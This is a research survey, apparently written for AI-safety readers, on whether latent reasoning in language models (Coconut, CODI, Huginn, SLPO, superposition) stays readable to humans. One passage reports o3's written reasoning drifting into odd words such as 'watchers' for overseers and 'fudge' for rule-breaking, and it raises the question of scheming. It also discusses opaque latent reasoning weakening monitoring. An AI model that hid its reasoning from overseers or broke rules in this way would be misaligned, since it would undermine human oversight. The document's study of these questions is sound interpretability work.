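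The method is hard to apply to latent reasoning. Making an attempt more likely requires a probability for each step, and a latent thought doesn't have one, because the model computes it instead of sampling it. You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, get around this with a method called SLPO. They switch off random parts of the network so that repeated attempts produce slightly different latent thoughts, and then treat these as draws from a bell curve. If $\mu_t$ is the average thought at step $t$, $\sigma_t^2$ the variance and $d$ the number of dimensions, a thought $h_t$ gets the score

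$$\log \tilde{\pi}(h_t) = -\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma_t^2) - \frac{\lVert h_t - \mu_t \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

Training moves the average towards the thoughts in attempts that score better than the others, and away from the thoughts in attempts that score worse. The score does not depend on the vocabulary. SLPO also omits the penalty that many such methods impose for straying from the original model.

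The effects so far are modest. With GPT-2, SLPO raised Coconut's accuracy on GSM8k from 34.1% to 35.6% and CODI's from 42.3% to 42.8%. It helped more when the model had several attempts at each problem. With Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B, SLPO raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts from 45.0% to 57.1% on an easier arithmetic set.

In every combination tested, consecutive latent thoughts became more distinct from each other, and the full set of thoughts occupied fewer independent directions. These measurements describe only the geometry of the thoughts, so they don't show whether the directions stand for anything familiar. The model may just have dropped leftovers of the written solutions that didn't help it. The runs also began from already trained Coconut or CODI models, so their latent steps started out tied to human solutions.

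*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which alternates between writing and short latent blocks. Reinforcement learning raised its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 66.7% to 79.3%. The reward adjusted the model only through the written parts, which limits the experiment as a test of drift in the latent steps. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these steps got their form mainly from the earlier training stage, in which latent positions gradually replaced written text.

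They also tested whether the latent steps matter, using problems that the model had solved with the help of latent mode. Replacing the latent vectors with zeros cut accuracy from 100% to 33.3%. Skipping the latent steps cut it to 81.0%, and random vectors of the same length only to 90.5%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the latent step performs problem-specific computation. The random vectors make this doubtful, since most answers survived when the vector's content was gone. (The reported fractions would also fit a test of just 21 problems.)

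Other attempts keep words in the process. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to latent steps is unstable, partly because random variation pushes the vectors into regions that the model can't handle. Yang and colleagues describe each latent step in this family of methods as a weighted mixture of word embeddings, which partly restores the rounding. For Ouro, *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) spreads the reward over all the loops through the token probabilities at each loop, which ties the loops to words more tightly than a reward on the last loop alone.

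Ordinary reinforcement learning has barely improved Ouro. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) found that 100 training steps raised the smaller model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 61.15% to 62.32%. *LoopRPT* (2026) attributes the difficulty to applying the reward to output tokens when the reasoning happens in the loops. According to *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026), Ouro's developers partly blamed software that assumes a fixed number of loops.

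| Model or method | Written steps it learned from | What training demands of a latent step | Strength of tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIM-CoT | Every step | A decoder can write the step from it | Very strong |
| Coconut, CODI | Deleted in stages, or written by a teacher | It leads to the remaining text or the teacher's final state | Strong |
| Ouro | None matched to loops | It predicts the next token | Weaker |
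| Huginn | None matched to loops | It leads to a state that predicts the next token | Weaker still |
| SLPO | Only those behind its starting model | It leads to a correct answer | Weakest in principle |

The last row needs the most caution. Its objective ties latent steps to human text the most loosely, but a short training run that starts from a CODI model may well leave those steps more human than Huginn's.

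### Strange words in written reasoning

Rewards can also change reasoning that a model writes out. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, studied the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and related models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that words such as "marinade", "illusions", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared far more often in this reasoning than in ordinary web text. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, read out a sample in an interview with 80,000 Hours: "Now, lighten disclaim overshadow intangible." He then asked whether the model was scheming, which no one can tell from the words.

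Some of the vocabulary was fairly easy to decode. "Watchers" often meant the humans overseeing the model, and "fudge" seemed to go with breaking rules. The meanings of "illusions" and "overshadow" changed between passages. According to a heading in the study's appendix, cited in the discussion of the forum post *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming*, unusual terminology increases during general reinforcement learning for capabilities, so the anti-scheming training the study tested was probably not the source.

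o3 still had most of the ties to human text. It had learned from that text, it used the same weights for its reasoning and its answers, and it rounded every step to a token. Its language drifted anyway, at least when nothing rewarded readability. Latent steps would probably drift under the same pressure, and nobody would notice the change by reading them.

The evidence for new concepts is much weaker. "Watchers" is an odd label for an ordinary idea, much like Gemma's use of "lack" to mean brevity. The words with shifting meanings are harder to judge. They might stand for something English has no word for, have several ordinary meanings depending on context, or be filler that nothing in training discouraged. A causal test would help, such as replacing "overshadow" with a plain word and checking whether the answers get worse.

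### Would a shift to neuralese bring new concepts?

People who expect AI companies to move to neuralese usually argue that it would be more efficient, because a vector can carry more than a token and words that people developed for talking to each other are unlikely to be the best medium for a machine's thought. But a better medium could carry the same concepts. A model might switch to vectors because they let it consider ten possible answers at once, each an ordinary number.

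Some people say they think without an inner voice, and Einstein described his own thinking as largely wordless. If these accounts are right, they suggest that reasoning doesn't need words. But they also count against the idea that wordless reasoning must be alien, because people without an inner voice work with the same ideas as everyone else.

Several of the obstacles to neuralese are also reasons to expect human concepts if developers do adopt it. The internet is full of written reasoning, but there is no comparable collection of latent thoughts. Training on text is also faster, because a model can process every position in a passage in parallel, whereas it has to process positions one at a time when vectors are fed back. A developer who wants latent reasoning will therefore probably train the model on text first and add the vectors later, which preserves its tie to human text. A model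 whose concepts were far from human ones would also have to translate them every time it wrote an email or a program.

The translation argument gives a reason to expect human concepts near the output, where the model has to produce words, but a much weaker reason to expect them in the middle of a long computation. If a model reasons for thousands of latent steps and translates once at the end, a small gain from alien concepts at each step could easily outweigh the added work of translation.

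Developers are also devoting a growing share of their compute to training after pretraining, where the signal often comes from the final result and the loss of parallel processing matters less. A model that went through extensive training of this kind in latent mode would have no written steps to copy, its latent steps would not be rounded to tokens, and it might take many of them before producing its next word. Any human concepts it kept would be due to pretraining and shared weights. SLPO doesn't show how long these would preserve human concepts, because its runs were short and its models small.

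## What can be read from the latent steps of small reasoning models

Coconut and CODI train models to reason in latent steps using written solutions. If the inheritance argument is right, those solutions should still be readable in the models' latent thoughts. To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B with each method, using six latent thoughts per problem. The problems came from GSM8k, which covers arithmetic, and from two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA.

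### Do the latent thoughts matter?

The logic puzzles use invented words. In one puzzle, Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus. These facts are scattered among dozens of others, and the model has to conclude that Tom is a zhorpus.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent reasoning short at every possible point and noted when the answer stopped changing. On the puzzles, the answer was nearly always final before the first latent thought. Models that reason in writing needed between 47% and 98% of their steps to reach their final answer. Replacing every latent thought with the average thought for its position changed accuracy on the puzzles by at most 0.2 percentage points.

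This is surprising because Coconut had seemed to help a lot. GPT-2 scored 98.0% on ProsQA with Coconut and 76.0% when trained to answer immediately. But the Coconut model had also trained on written solutions, and the other model had not. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained a single GPT-2 model to answer both with and without latent thoughts, it scored 94.2% either way. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* likewise reports that Coconut reached 96.6% accuracy with no latent thoughts.

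The puzzles are therefore a poor place to look for alien abstractions, because a latent thought that decodes to gibberish there probably does nothing, even if it looks alien.

On arithmetic the latent thoughts do matter, though much more in some models than in others:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of thoughts used before the answer settles | Accuracy lost with average thoughts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
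| Coconut, GPT-2 | 33.1% | 69% | 26.0 points |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 42.2% | 54% | 31.5 points |
| Coconut, Llama | 35.7% | 23% | 5.8 points |
| CODI, Llama | 56.0% | 38% | 25.0 points |

Coconut on Llama hardly needs its latent thoughts, so reading them can explain only a small part of how it reaches its answers. (Its accuracy is also 9.6 points below an earlier published figure for the same combination, though Dilgren and Wiegreffe trust their own result.)

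### Searching for the schoolchild's solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether the latent thoughts contain a known solution by taking the ten highest-scoring tokens for each thought and searching them backwards from the answer. For Carmen's puzzles, the search starts at 70 and finds 40 and 30 at earlier positions, then 5 and 8 before the 40, and 3 and 10 before the 30. The sixth thought, just before the model computes 70, has 30 again in second place, as we would expect if the model were retrieving it for the final sum.

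The search ignores plus and times signs because they rarely appear in the latent thoughts. It can show that 3, 10 and 30 appear in the right order, but not that the model multiplied.

With Coconut on GPT-2, the search found the complete reference solution in 54% of the problems that the model answered correctly. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and accepting any number from the question, even if no latent thought shows it, raised it to 93%. The other three models reached 65% to 71% on this loosest measure, but only 8% to 17% when numbers from the question also had to appear in a latent thought. Their latent thoughts tend to show the results of steps but not the numbers that went into them.

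The loosest measure is reasonable, since the model can look these numbers up in the question, but it is much easier to satisfy. Finding 30 and 40 would be enough for Carmen's puzzles, and a single number would be enough for a two-step problem. The success rate also falls steeply as the number of steps increases, from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step problems for Coconut on GPT-2, and from 85% to 20% for CODI on GPT-2.

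To test whether the search could succeed by luck, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for five solutions taken from other problems, and found at least one of them in only 2% to 8% of cases. So the lists are not varied enough to contain just any solution. This control is a bit easy to pass, though, because a model working on Carmen's puzzles is likely to produce numbers related to them. A harder control would combine her own numbers wrongly, as in 3 × 5 = 15.

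In 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong, the latent thoughts still contained a correct solution by the loosest measure. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the model must find how much she started with. Coconut on GPT-2 shows 5 and 8, then 40, then 100 in its latent thoughts, and answers 140. It seems to have made the very human mistake of adding the 40 instead of subtracting it. The right answer, 60, is sixth on the list of candidates when the model answers.

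### Changing a number in the question

This search works only when researchers already know a solution to look for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's other method derives candidate steps from the latent thoughts themselves and then tests each one by changing the question.

In one example, Ali has won 22 medals, Izzy has won 5 fewer, and the total number of medals given out is 10 times what the two have together. In CODI on Llama, the top number for the third latent thought is 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or from 22 + 5 − 10. If Ali has 23 medals instead, both formulas predict 18, and the top number changes to 18. If Izzy has 6 fewer, the first formula predicts 16 and the second predicts 18, and the top number is 16. If the 10 becomes a 20, the first still predicts 17 and the second predicts 7, and the top number stays at 17. Only the first formula fits every result.

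They made three such changes for each proposed step, on 460 problems whose numbers suited the method. Among the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, they found a complete solution in 93% of cases if each step had to pass one of its three checks, 84% if it had to pass two, and 67% if it had to pass all three. The 93% figure is the least reliable, since the wrong formula for Izzy's medals also passed one check. The 67% figure may be too low, because a model can make an arithmetic error when a number changes.

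For Coconut, moving from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model lowered the rate by as much as 49 points, while CODI's rates differed by at most 8 points. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that the larger Coconut model reveals much less of its reasoning. The table suggests that this is because the model does most of its computation outside the latent thoughts.

A successful check shows that the decoded number depends on the question as the formula predicts. It doesn't show that later steps use the number, because the experimenters changed the question and didn't directly change the latent thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge this and describe the solutions they recover as plausible hypotheses.

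### Swapping the vectors

Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, intervened on the latent thoughts of a CODI model built on Llama-3.2-1B. They wrote twenty templates for three-step problems and filled them with small numbers. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The intermediate results are 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 × 2 = 16, and the answer is 8 + 16 = 24. Vocabulary projection showed the 8 in the third latent thought and the 16 in the fifth.

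Cywinski and colleagues then replaced one latent thought at a time with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy did not change when those problems had the same intermediate values, but when they had different values, replacing the third or fifth thought lowered it noticeably. If an average vector for 20 replaces the one for 16, for example, the answer that follows from the inserted value is 8 + 20 = 28 team members. Such answers were much more common than with a random vector, though the researchers say the rate was not very high. The model could still partly work out the original answer from the question.

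To remove the influence of the question's specific numbers, the researchers averaged the model's internal states over 50 versions of each template. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring its original latent thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Averaged latent thoughts from other problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well.

This comes close to a faithful paraphrase. Averaging the latent thoughts of many problems whose second intermediate value is 16 is a way to turn the text "16" back into a vector. On these templates, the model was about as accurate with the rebuilt vector as with its own, so anything else the original held made no measurable difference to accuracy. The result covers only problems with one fixed structure, and accuracy is a coarser measure than the full set of probabilities in the definition of a paraphrase.

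The benefit of latent thoughts is also less clear than it first appeared. Cywinski and colleagues trained one model that could answer directly or use latent thoughts, and it scored 36.7% on GSM8k when answering directly and 41.6% when using latent thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained the same kind of model and found that latent thoughts lowered its score by 2.4 points.

### Longer chains

Problems with two or three steps put little strain on six latent thoughts. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a tiny CODI model with three layers on chains of up to 31 steps. At each step the model has to multiply the running result $s_{t-1}$ by the next number $x_t$, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by 50:

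$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

Given 6, 9 and 4, the first step yields 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5. The second step yields 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

On two-step chains, Liang and Pan could read the intermediate result (here, 5) from all six latent thoughts. They then replaced a thought with the corresponding one from a chain that had the same last number but a different intermediate result. Replacing the first thought switched the model to the other chain's answer in 80% of cases, and replacing the second did so in 72%. Replacing the fifth did so in only 0.5% of cases, and replacing the sixth never did. Anyone relying on decoding alone would therefore have wrongly concluded that all six thoughts contributed to the answer.

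The model carried out the final step when it was about to answer, not in the latent thoughts. At that point, it read the last number directly from the question and combined it with the intermediate result.

With three steps, both intermediate results appeared in most training runs. With four or more, only the last one or two did, even when the model had as many as 20 latent thoughts. Liang and Pan explain this by how much of the earlier chain stops affecting the answer. For example, multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible remainders, so ten different running results become the same one and the differences between them no longer matter. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and merge results in this way. With a prime modulus such as 41, no input merges results, so every earlier step still affects the answer. With prime moduli, accuracy dropped sharply and the intermediate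 results could no longer be read from the latent thoughts. A similar task without arithmetic, in which Liang and Pan directly controlled how many operations merged results, showed the same pattern.

Forgetting explains why the model doesn't need a full record of the chain, but not how it reaches the last intermediate result without showing the earlier ones. With prime moduli, the model mostly fails, most likely because it never learned the steps. With a modulus of 50, it may combine several steps into one or hold the earlier results in a form that the tools don't detect.

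Liang and Pan could still read the intermediate results after they removed the loss term that pulls the student's vectors towards the teacher's, but not after they also stopped training the model to write out solutions. This is direct evidence for the inheritance argument, since it suggests that learning to write out the steps makes the latent ones readable. However, the evidence comes from a very small model on a single artificial task.

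### Models of up to eight billion parameters

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with Coconut and CODI. They compared the latent thoughts with the hidden states at the end of each written step. A linear map, fitted on data from 1,000 problems, brought the two sets of vectors much closer together. When they projected the latent thoughts onto the vocabulary, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time.

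Chang and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts are faithful, compressed encodings of the written steps. The 38% accuracy is better than random guessing, but because equations repeat the same few symbols, always guessing the most common one might beat random guessing too.

Their causal tests are harder to reconcile with that conclusion. Removing all the latent thoughts changed only 10.7% of the answers. Inserting the latent thoughts from a different problem changed 2.5%, whereas inserting a different written chain of thought changed 95%. If the latent thoughts faithfully encoded reasoning that the model relied on, replacing them should change many more answers.

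Chang and colleagues put more weight on their finding that small edits pushing an early latent thought towards the correct answer changed 24.1% of answers. Related edits improved accuracy on mathematics problems by 0.4 to 1.8 points. These results show that the rest of the network responds to the vectors, but not that the model ordinarily depends on what they contain, because almost any input to a network can be adjusted to change its output. Chang and colleagues also don't specify which of their models produced the decoding and removal figures, so those figures can't show whether latent thoughts become harder to read as models grow.

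### Huginn

Huginn never had written steps matched to its loops, which makes it a better test of what happens when the tie to human solutions is loose. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* gave it short sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to reply with the answer only. The study read the hidden states in two ways. One was ordinary vocabulary projection. The other passed each state through the coda, Huginn's last two layers, before projecting it. Here are some of the top tokens from two of the four layers in the loop:

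| Layer in the loop | Direct projection | Through the coda first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | "5", "3", "1" | "answer", "clarification", "spa" |
| Fourth | "unity", "friendships", "impulse" | "6", "5", "1" |

The fourth layer's vectors give ordinary digits when the coda processes them before projection. Someone who saw only their direct projection might well call the layer's contents alien. The layer's output goes to both the coda and the next loop, which may be why its format differs from that of the other layers.

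The study then looked for signs that Huginn works step by step. If Huginn first computes 2 × 3 = 6 and then 6 + 1 = 7, the 6 should climb the list of likely tokens in early loops and the 7 should follow. On 67 sums that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer climbed together, and the final answer generally ranked higher. In most cases the order reversed around the sixth loop, which might mean the model was rechecking its answer against the intermediate result. In a research sprint published by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, decoded answers moved from wrong to right over successive loops, which is as consistent with gradually refining a guess as with working in separate steps.

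These results are weak evidence about alien reasoning, because Huginn is bad at the task. It got only 19% of the short sums right. On GSM8k without written steps, it scored 3.1% with 4 loops and 4.9% with 32. Its loops may not contain any multi-step reasoning. The study doesn't rule out steps that its tools couldn't detect.

### When a step can't be decoded

When researchers can't find a step they expect, the step may be absent, it may be encoded differently from what their tools assume, or the model may be using an alien abstraction instead. Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined cases in which their search failed even though the model answered correctly. In the examples they give, the step was either absent or encoded differently.

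In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 36 and Rani has 46. The reference solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76 before adding Rani's 46. Coconut on GPT-2 never shows a 76, apparently because it adds all three numbers at once. Another problem requires calculating 30% of 120 watermelons, and the reference solution multiplies by 30/100. The latent thoughts show a 30 but no 100, so the model seems to encode the percentage differently.

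Some failures could be of either kind. In a problem about recycling, the solution is 6 + 15 = 21 and then 21 × 4 = 84. The 21 never appears, but 210 and 2100 do. The model may have done both operations in one step, or the projection may have garbled the 21. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that their figures underestimate how interpretable the models are. That is plausible for cases like this one, but a few worked examples can't show that every failure can be explained in one of these ways.

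Causal tests help separate the possibilities. If removing a latent thought changes nothing, the thought probably did not contain the missing step, although the model might hold a second copy elsewhere. If removing it changes the answer, researchers can try other ways of reading it, as with Huginn's coda, or train a program to translate it. An alien abstraction would have to affect the answer and remain unreadable after every such attempt, including attempts to teach people what it does. Until researchers have made these attempts, they can only call an undecoded vector that affects the answer unexplained.

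Such vectors may already exist in CODI. Cywinski and colleagues found that accuracy stayed the same when they replaced the latent thoughts other than the third and fifth with averages from problems with different intermediate values. So those thoughts contain little information specific to the problem. The researchers suggest that they may represent general mathematical computations, but haven't identified any. They also warn that models trained purely by reinforcement learning, with no written solutions to learn from, may develop "more alien representations" that would be harder to interpret with vocabulary projection.

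## Mixtures of familiar concepts versus new concepts

A latent thought may match no single word because it blends several familiar concepts, as when 30 and 40 are both still candidates for the next step. A blend of candidate steps is a superposed thought, and a person could read it as a list. A latent thought may instead represent a concept that no word or combination of words expresses. Only this second kind could be an alien abstraction, so when researchers can't decode a vector, it matters which kind it is.

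### A list with weights

Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. A latent thought $z$ is a mixture if

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{V} w_i\, e_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{V} w_i = 1.$$

Without the conditions on the weights, practically every vector would be a weighted sum of GPT-2's tokens, in endlessly many ways, because GPT-2 has 50,257 token vectors in a space of 768 dimensions. Even with the conditions, a mixture may need up to 769 tokens (Carathéodory's theorem), and a list that long is hardly easier to interpret than raw numbers. Calling a thought a mixture is therefore informative only if a few tokens have most of the weight.

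When they do, the weighted list can be a faithful paraphrase of the vector, unless the vector also encodes how the candidates are linked and later steps use those links.

Take a graph with four nodes, A, B, C and D, and arrows from A to B, from A to C and from B to D. A model has to find out what can be reached from A. After two steps it has reached everything, and its thought might be

$$z = \tfrac{1}{4}(a + b + c + d),$$

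where each letter is the vector for that node. Now move the last arrow so that it runs from C to D. The thought stays exactly the same, because the sum doesn't record which route led to D. That makes no difference if the question is whether D can be reached. If the question asks for the last stop before D, the answer is B in one graph and C in the other, but the model can look up the arrow in the question. The list "A, B, C and D, equally weighted" is still a faithful paraphrase here, since the thought itself never contained the route.

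Suppose instead that the model stores the route in the thought, by adding a direction $\ell$ that means "D was reached through B":

$$z' = \tfrac{1}{4}(a + b + c + d) + 0.2\,\ell.$$

The list is true of $z'$ but omits $\ell$, so a model that relied on $\ell$ would lose the route if someone rebuilt its thought from the list. A sentence can easily include the link, as in "All four can be reached, D by way of B." Lost links are therefore much less of a problem for language than for lists, though stating them could make a paraphrase very long, since 20 candidates have 190 possible pairs.

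### The claim that Coconut searches in parallel

The best-known claim about superposed thoughts comes from Hao and colleagues, who designed the ProsQA puzzles to require search. Each puzzle is a graph whose arrows stand for statements such as "every lempus is a rorpus." A breadth-first search visits every node one step from the start, then every node two steps away, and so on. A model that writes out its steps has to name one node at a time, and a bad choice may lead to a dead end. In one puzzle, such a model reached a dead end and then invented an arrow that wasn't in the question.

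"Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space" examines Coconut's reasoning by stopping it after one or two latent thoughts, making it continue in words, and recording the probability of each concept it might name first. In one problem, about a character called Alex, there were four possible first steps. After one thought, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus", another of the four. A greedy search would have continued from "lempus". Across the test set, the probability was spread over several candidates after the first thought and more concentrated after the second. The paper argues that delaying the choice of path helps because nodes near the end of the graph are easier to judge, and the model's probabilities did separate right from wrong nodes more clearly there.

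This probe is weak evidence of parallel search because any language model spreads probability over several next words when more than one is plausible. That spread doesn't show that a latent thought contained four nodes or that the next thought explored each of them.

The Coconut researchers' own comparisons also give reason for doubt. They trained a version that replaced every latent thought with a fixed "pause" token, so no vectors were fed back. It scored 96.6% on ProsQA, against 97.0% for Coconut. Another version, which deleted the written steps and put nothing in their place, scored 95.5%. Feeding vectors back therefore made little difference on ProsQA, the puzzles where the researchers reported the search. It made more difference on GSM8k, where Coconut scored 34.1% and the other two versions scored 24.1% and 21.6%.

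### A small network that can do it

Whether Coconut searches this way or not, a network of its type can. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, (a different team from the one behind Ouro) prove it by specifying the weights of a two-layer transformer. If $\mathcal{V}_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ steps of the start and $u_v$ is the vector for node $v$, the network's thought after $c$ steps is

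$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{V}_c|}} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}_c} u_v.$$

In the original four-node graph, the formula gives $t_0 = a$, $t_1 = (a+b+c)/\sqrt{3}$, and $t_2 = (a+b+c+d)/2$. The weights in $t_1$ and $t_2$ add up to more than one because the formula fixes the vector's length rather than the sum of its weights, but each thought points in the same direction as an equal mixture.

The prompt lists the arrows, each followed by a marker. In the first layer, each marker copies its arrow's source and target into separate parts of its vector. In the second layer, attention compares the current thought with the source of every arrow. Since $t_1$ contains $b$, the arrow from B to D matches, and attention adds its target $d$ to the thought. The arrows from A also match, but they only add $b$ and $c$ again. An MLP then removes small weights left by stray attention and makes the remaining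 weights equal. Finally, the network compares the thought with the two destinations named in the question and picks the one with the stronger signal.

The links between nodes stay in the prompt, so the thought doesn't have to include them, and a plain list of nodes would faithfully paraphrase every step. Both the units and the procedure are familiar human concepts.

The network needs as many steps as the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two nodes. The best known result for transformers that have a fixed number of layers and write out their reasoning takes on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ nodes. Zhu and colleagues don't prove that written reasoning has to take that long, and leave a lower bound to future work. Their construction also puts every token's vector at right angles to all the others. This requires at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, and GPT-2 has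 far fewer.

They also trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA, with a separate token for each node. It solved nearly all of the puzzles. The same model trained to write out its steps solved about 75%, and a twelve-layer model trained that way solved 83%. Guessing gets 50%. At the first step, arrows starting from a node already reached got an average attention score of 2.12, and the others got 0.04. By the fourth step, arrows on the correct route scored 2.23, while the average arrow from a reached node scored 0.29. The trained model therefore weights its candidates much less evenly than the construction does.

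This model was trained only on correct routes, yet it surprisingly learned to keep considering others. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified two-layer model. The index-matching logit, the paper's measure of how strongly the model searches locally, stays bounded during training. This lets the model keep several continuations, whereas unbounded growth would presumably make it settle on one too early.

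### Mixtures by design

Another approach is to force every latent thought to be a mixture. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, begin from the observation that a model's final hidden states lie in a very different region from its word embeddings, although Coconut feeds the first into layers trained on the second. Their method, Latent-SFT, turns a hidden state $h$ into weights over the vocabulary and then takes the weighted average of the embeddings:

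$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{W^{\top} h}{\tau}\right), \qquad z = \sum_{v} \alpha_v\, e_v,$$

where $W$ is the unembedding matrix (with one column per token here) and $\tau$ controls how evenly the weight spreads. To get training targets, they cut written solutions into pieces of two or four tokens and train an encoder to produce one mixture for each piece, from which the model must be able to write the rest of the solution. They then train the model to produce such mixtures without seeing the solution.

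With pieces of two tokens, Llama-3.2-1B scored 52.4% on GSM8k using about 13 latent thoughts per problem, compared with 49.4% for written reasoning using about 70 tokens. When Deng and colleagues fed back raw hidden states within the same method, accuracy fell to 41.1%. The ranking was the same for a seven-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where it scored 79.8% with mixtures, 73.8% with written reasoning and 67.8% with raw states. They capped all reasoning at about 4,000 tokens, which probably cut off more of the written solutions. Like SIM-CoT, the method gives developers a practical reason to keep latent thoughts close to words, because these models did worse when their latent thoughts were not tied to the vocabulary.

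They also claim that the thoughts follow three or four solutions at once. To measure this, they had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to each problem and gave each one a score: the logarithm of the probability that the latent thoughts assign to its tokens, averaged over the steps. A softmax turns the scores into shares $P_m$, and the effective number of solutions is

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \exp\!\left(-\sum_m P_m \log P_m\right).$$

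One solution with all the support gives 1, and two with equal support give 2. They count anything above 1.7 as parallel reasoning.

That threshold is too easy to pass. Suppose there are two solutions, and at each of 12 steps the second solution's tokens get half as much probability as the first's. Multiplying over the steps makes the second solution's support 4,096 times smaller. But the score averages over steps, so the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 1.89. Solutions to the same problem also share many numbers, so a model that follows one solution raises the scores of the others. The measure is a readout of the thoughts and doesn't test whether later steps use more than one solution.

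Their printed example shows how odd a chain of mixtures can look. In the problem, a woman has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model gives the correct answer, 18, but the top tokens of its latent thoughts read "47 <<000=>>9218 <<18", which they call unintelligible to humans. Each thought is still a mixture of word vectors by construction, and the string ends with a 9, a 2 and an 18, which fit 9 × 2 = 18. The string shows only the top token at each position, so it leaves out the rest of each mixture.

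The constraint on form doesn't determine what the thoughts mean, though. A model could learn to use a particular blend of "7", "000" and a bracket as a code for something unrelated to any of them. The weights could encode a new concept this way, and a perfectly accurate list of the tokens in the blend would not reveal it.

### Where mixtures survive

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) looked for superposed thoughts in three kinds of model. They distinguished forced superposition, where the experimenter builds the mixture and feeds it to the model, from learned superposition, which emerges from training on a task that rewards exploring several paths.

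For the forced kind, they used Soft Thinking, a training-free method that replaces each sampled token with the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities. On QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, replacing a mixture with its most likely token left the internal vectors almost unchanged, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. They conclude that the model collapses the mixture within its first few layers.

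There was little to collapse, however, because the weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, slightly less than a 95–5 split between two tokens. When the weights were more evenly split, it was often between punctuation marks such as "(" and "{", which is not evidence of rival lines of reasoning. A fairer test used equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens in Pythia-1B. The entropy of the predictions dropped sharply in the last layers, but stayed near its maximum in a copy of the network with random weights. The drop grew gradually over pretraining. This shows that pretraining teaches a model to settle on one next token. It is weaker evidence that the model ignored the rest of the mixture, since a network can combine several inputs and still make a confident prediction, as the two-layer construction does when it answers.

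The second kind of model was pretrained and then fine-tuned with Coconut on ProsQA. Removing the latent thoughts did not lower GPT-2's score, and it lowered the scores of three other small models by at most 1.0 point. This agrees with the finding that answers to these puzzles are usually determined before the first latent thought. The final answer also dominated the readout from the start, whereas a step-by-step search should have shown the next node first. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe this as a shortcut in which the model finds the answer in one forward pass and then copies it forward.

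Models trained from scratch behaved differently. These used a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of just 40 tokens. Their thoughts gave the most probability to the correct next node and a good deal to its rivals, and the models needed them:

| Model trained from scratch | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 layers, width 768 | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 4 layers, width 768 | 96.2% | 16.0% |
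| 8 layers, width 768 | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| 12 layers, width 768 | 91.2% | 34.1% |

Each question offers two answers, so a model that had only lost its reasoning should get about half the questions right. The score of 13.8% means that removing the thoughts also disrupted how the model answers, which explains part of the drop.

Width mattered more than depth. With total parameters held at about 15 million, a model with 2 layers and width 768 averaged 96.0% over three runs, while one with 12 layers and width 320 averaged 72.4% and hardly used its thoughts. This is expected from the construction by Zhu and colleagues, because each node in a sum needs its own direction for the sum to stay readable.

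The clearest superposed thoughts appear in models that never learned any human language, and they consist of the nodes named in the question. This is less surprising given that the models were trained to predict those same nodes at every stage. Training without human text doesn't produce new units if the task still supplies familiar ones.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues doubt that mixtures of tokens are the main advantage of latent reasoning. They suggest that the advantage may instead be the freedom to carry out intermediate computations that don't correspond to any word. Those would be new concepts, but the readout they used could not have found them because it only ranks the nodes in the question.

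### The same patterns without recurrence

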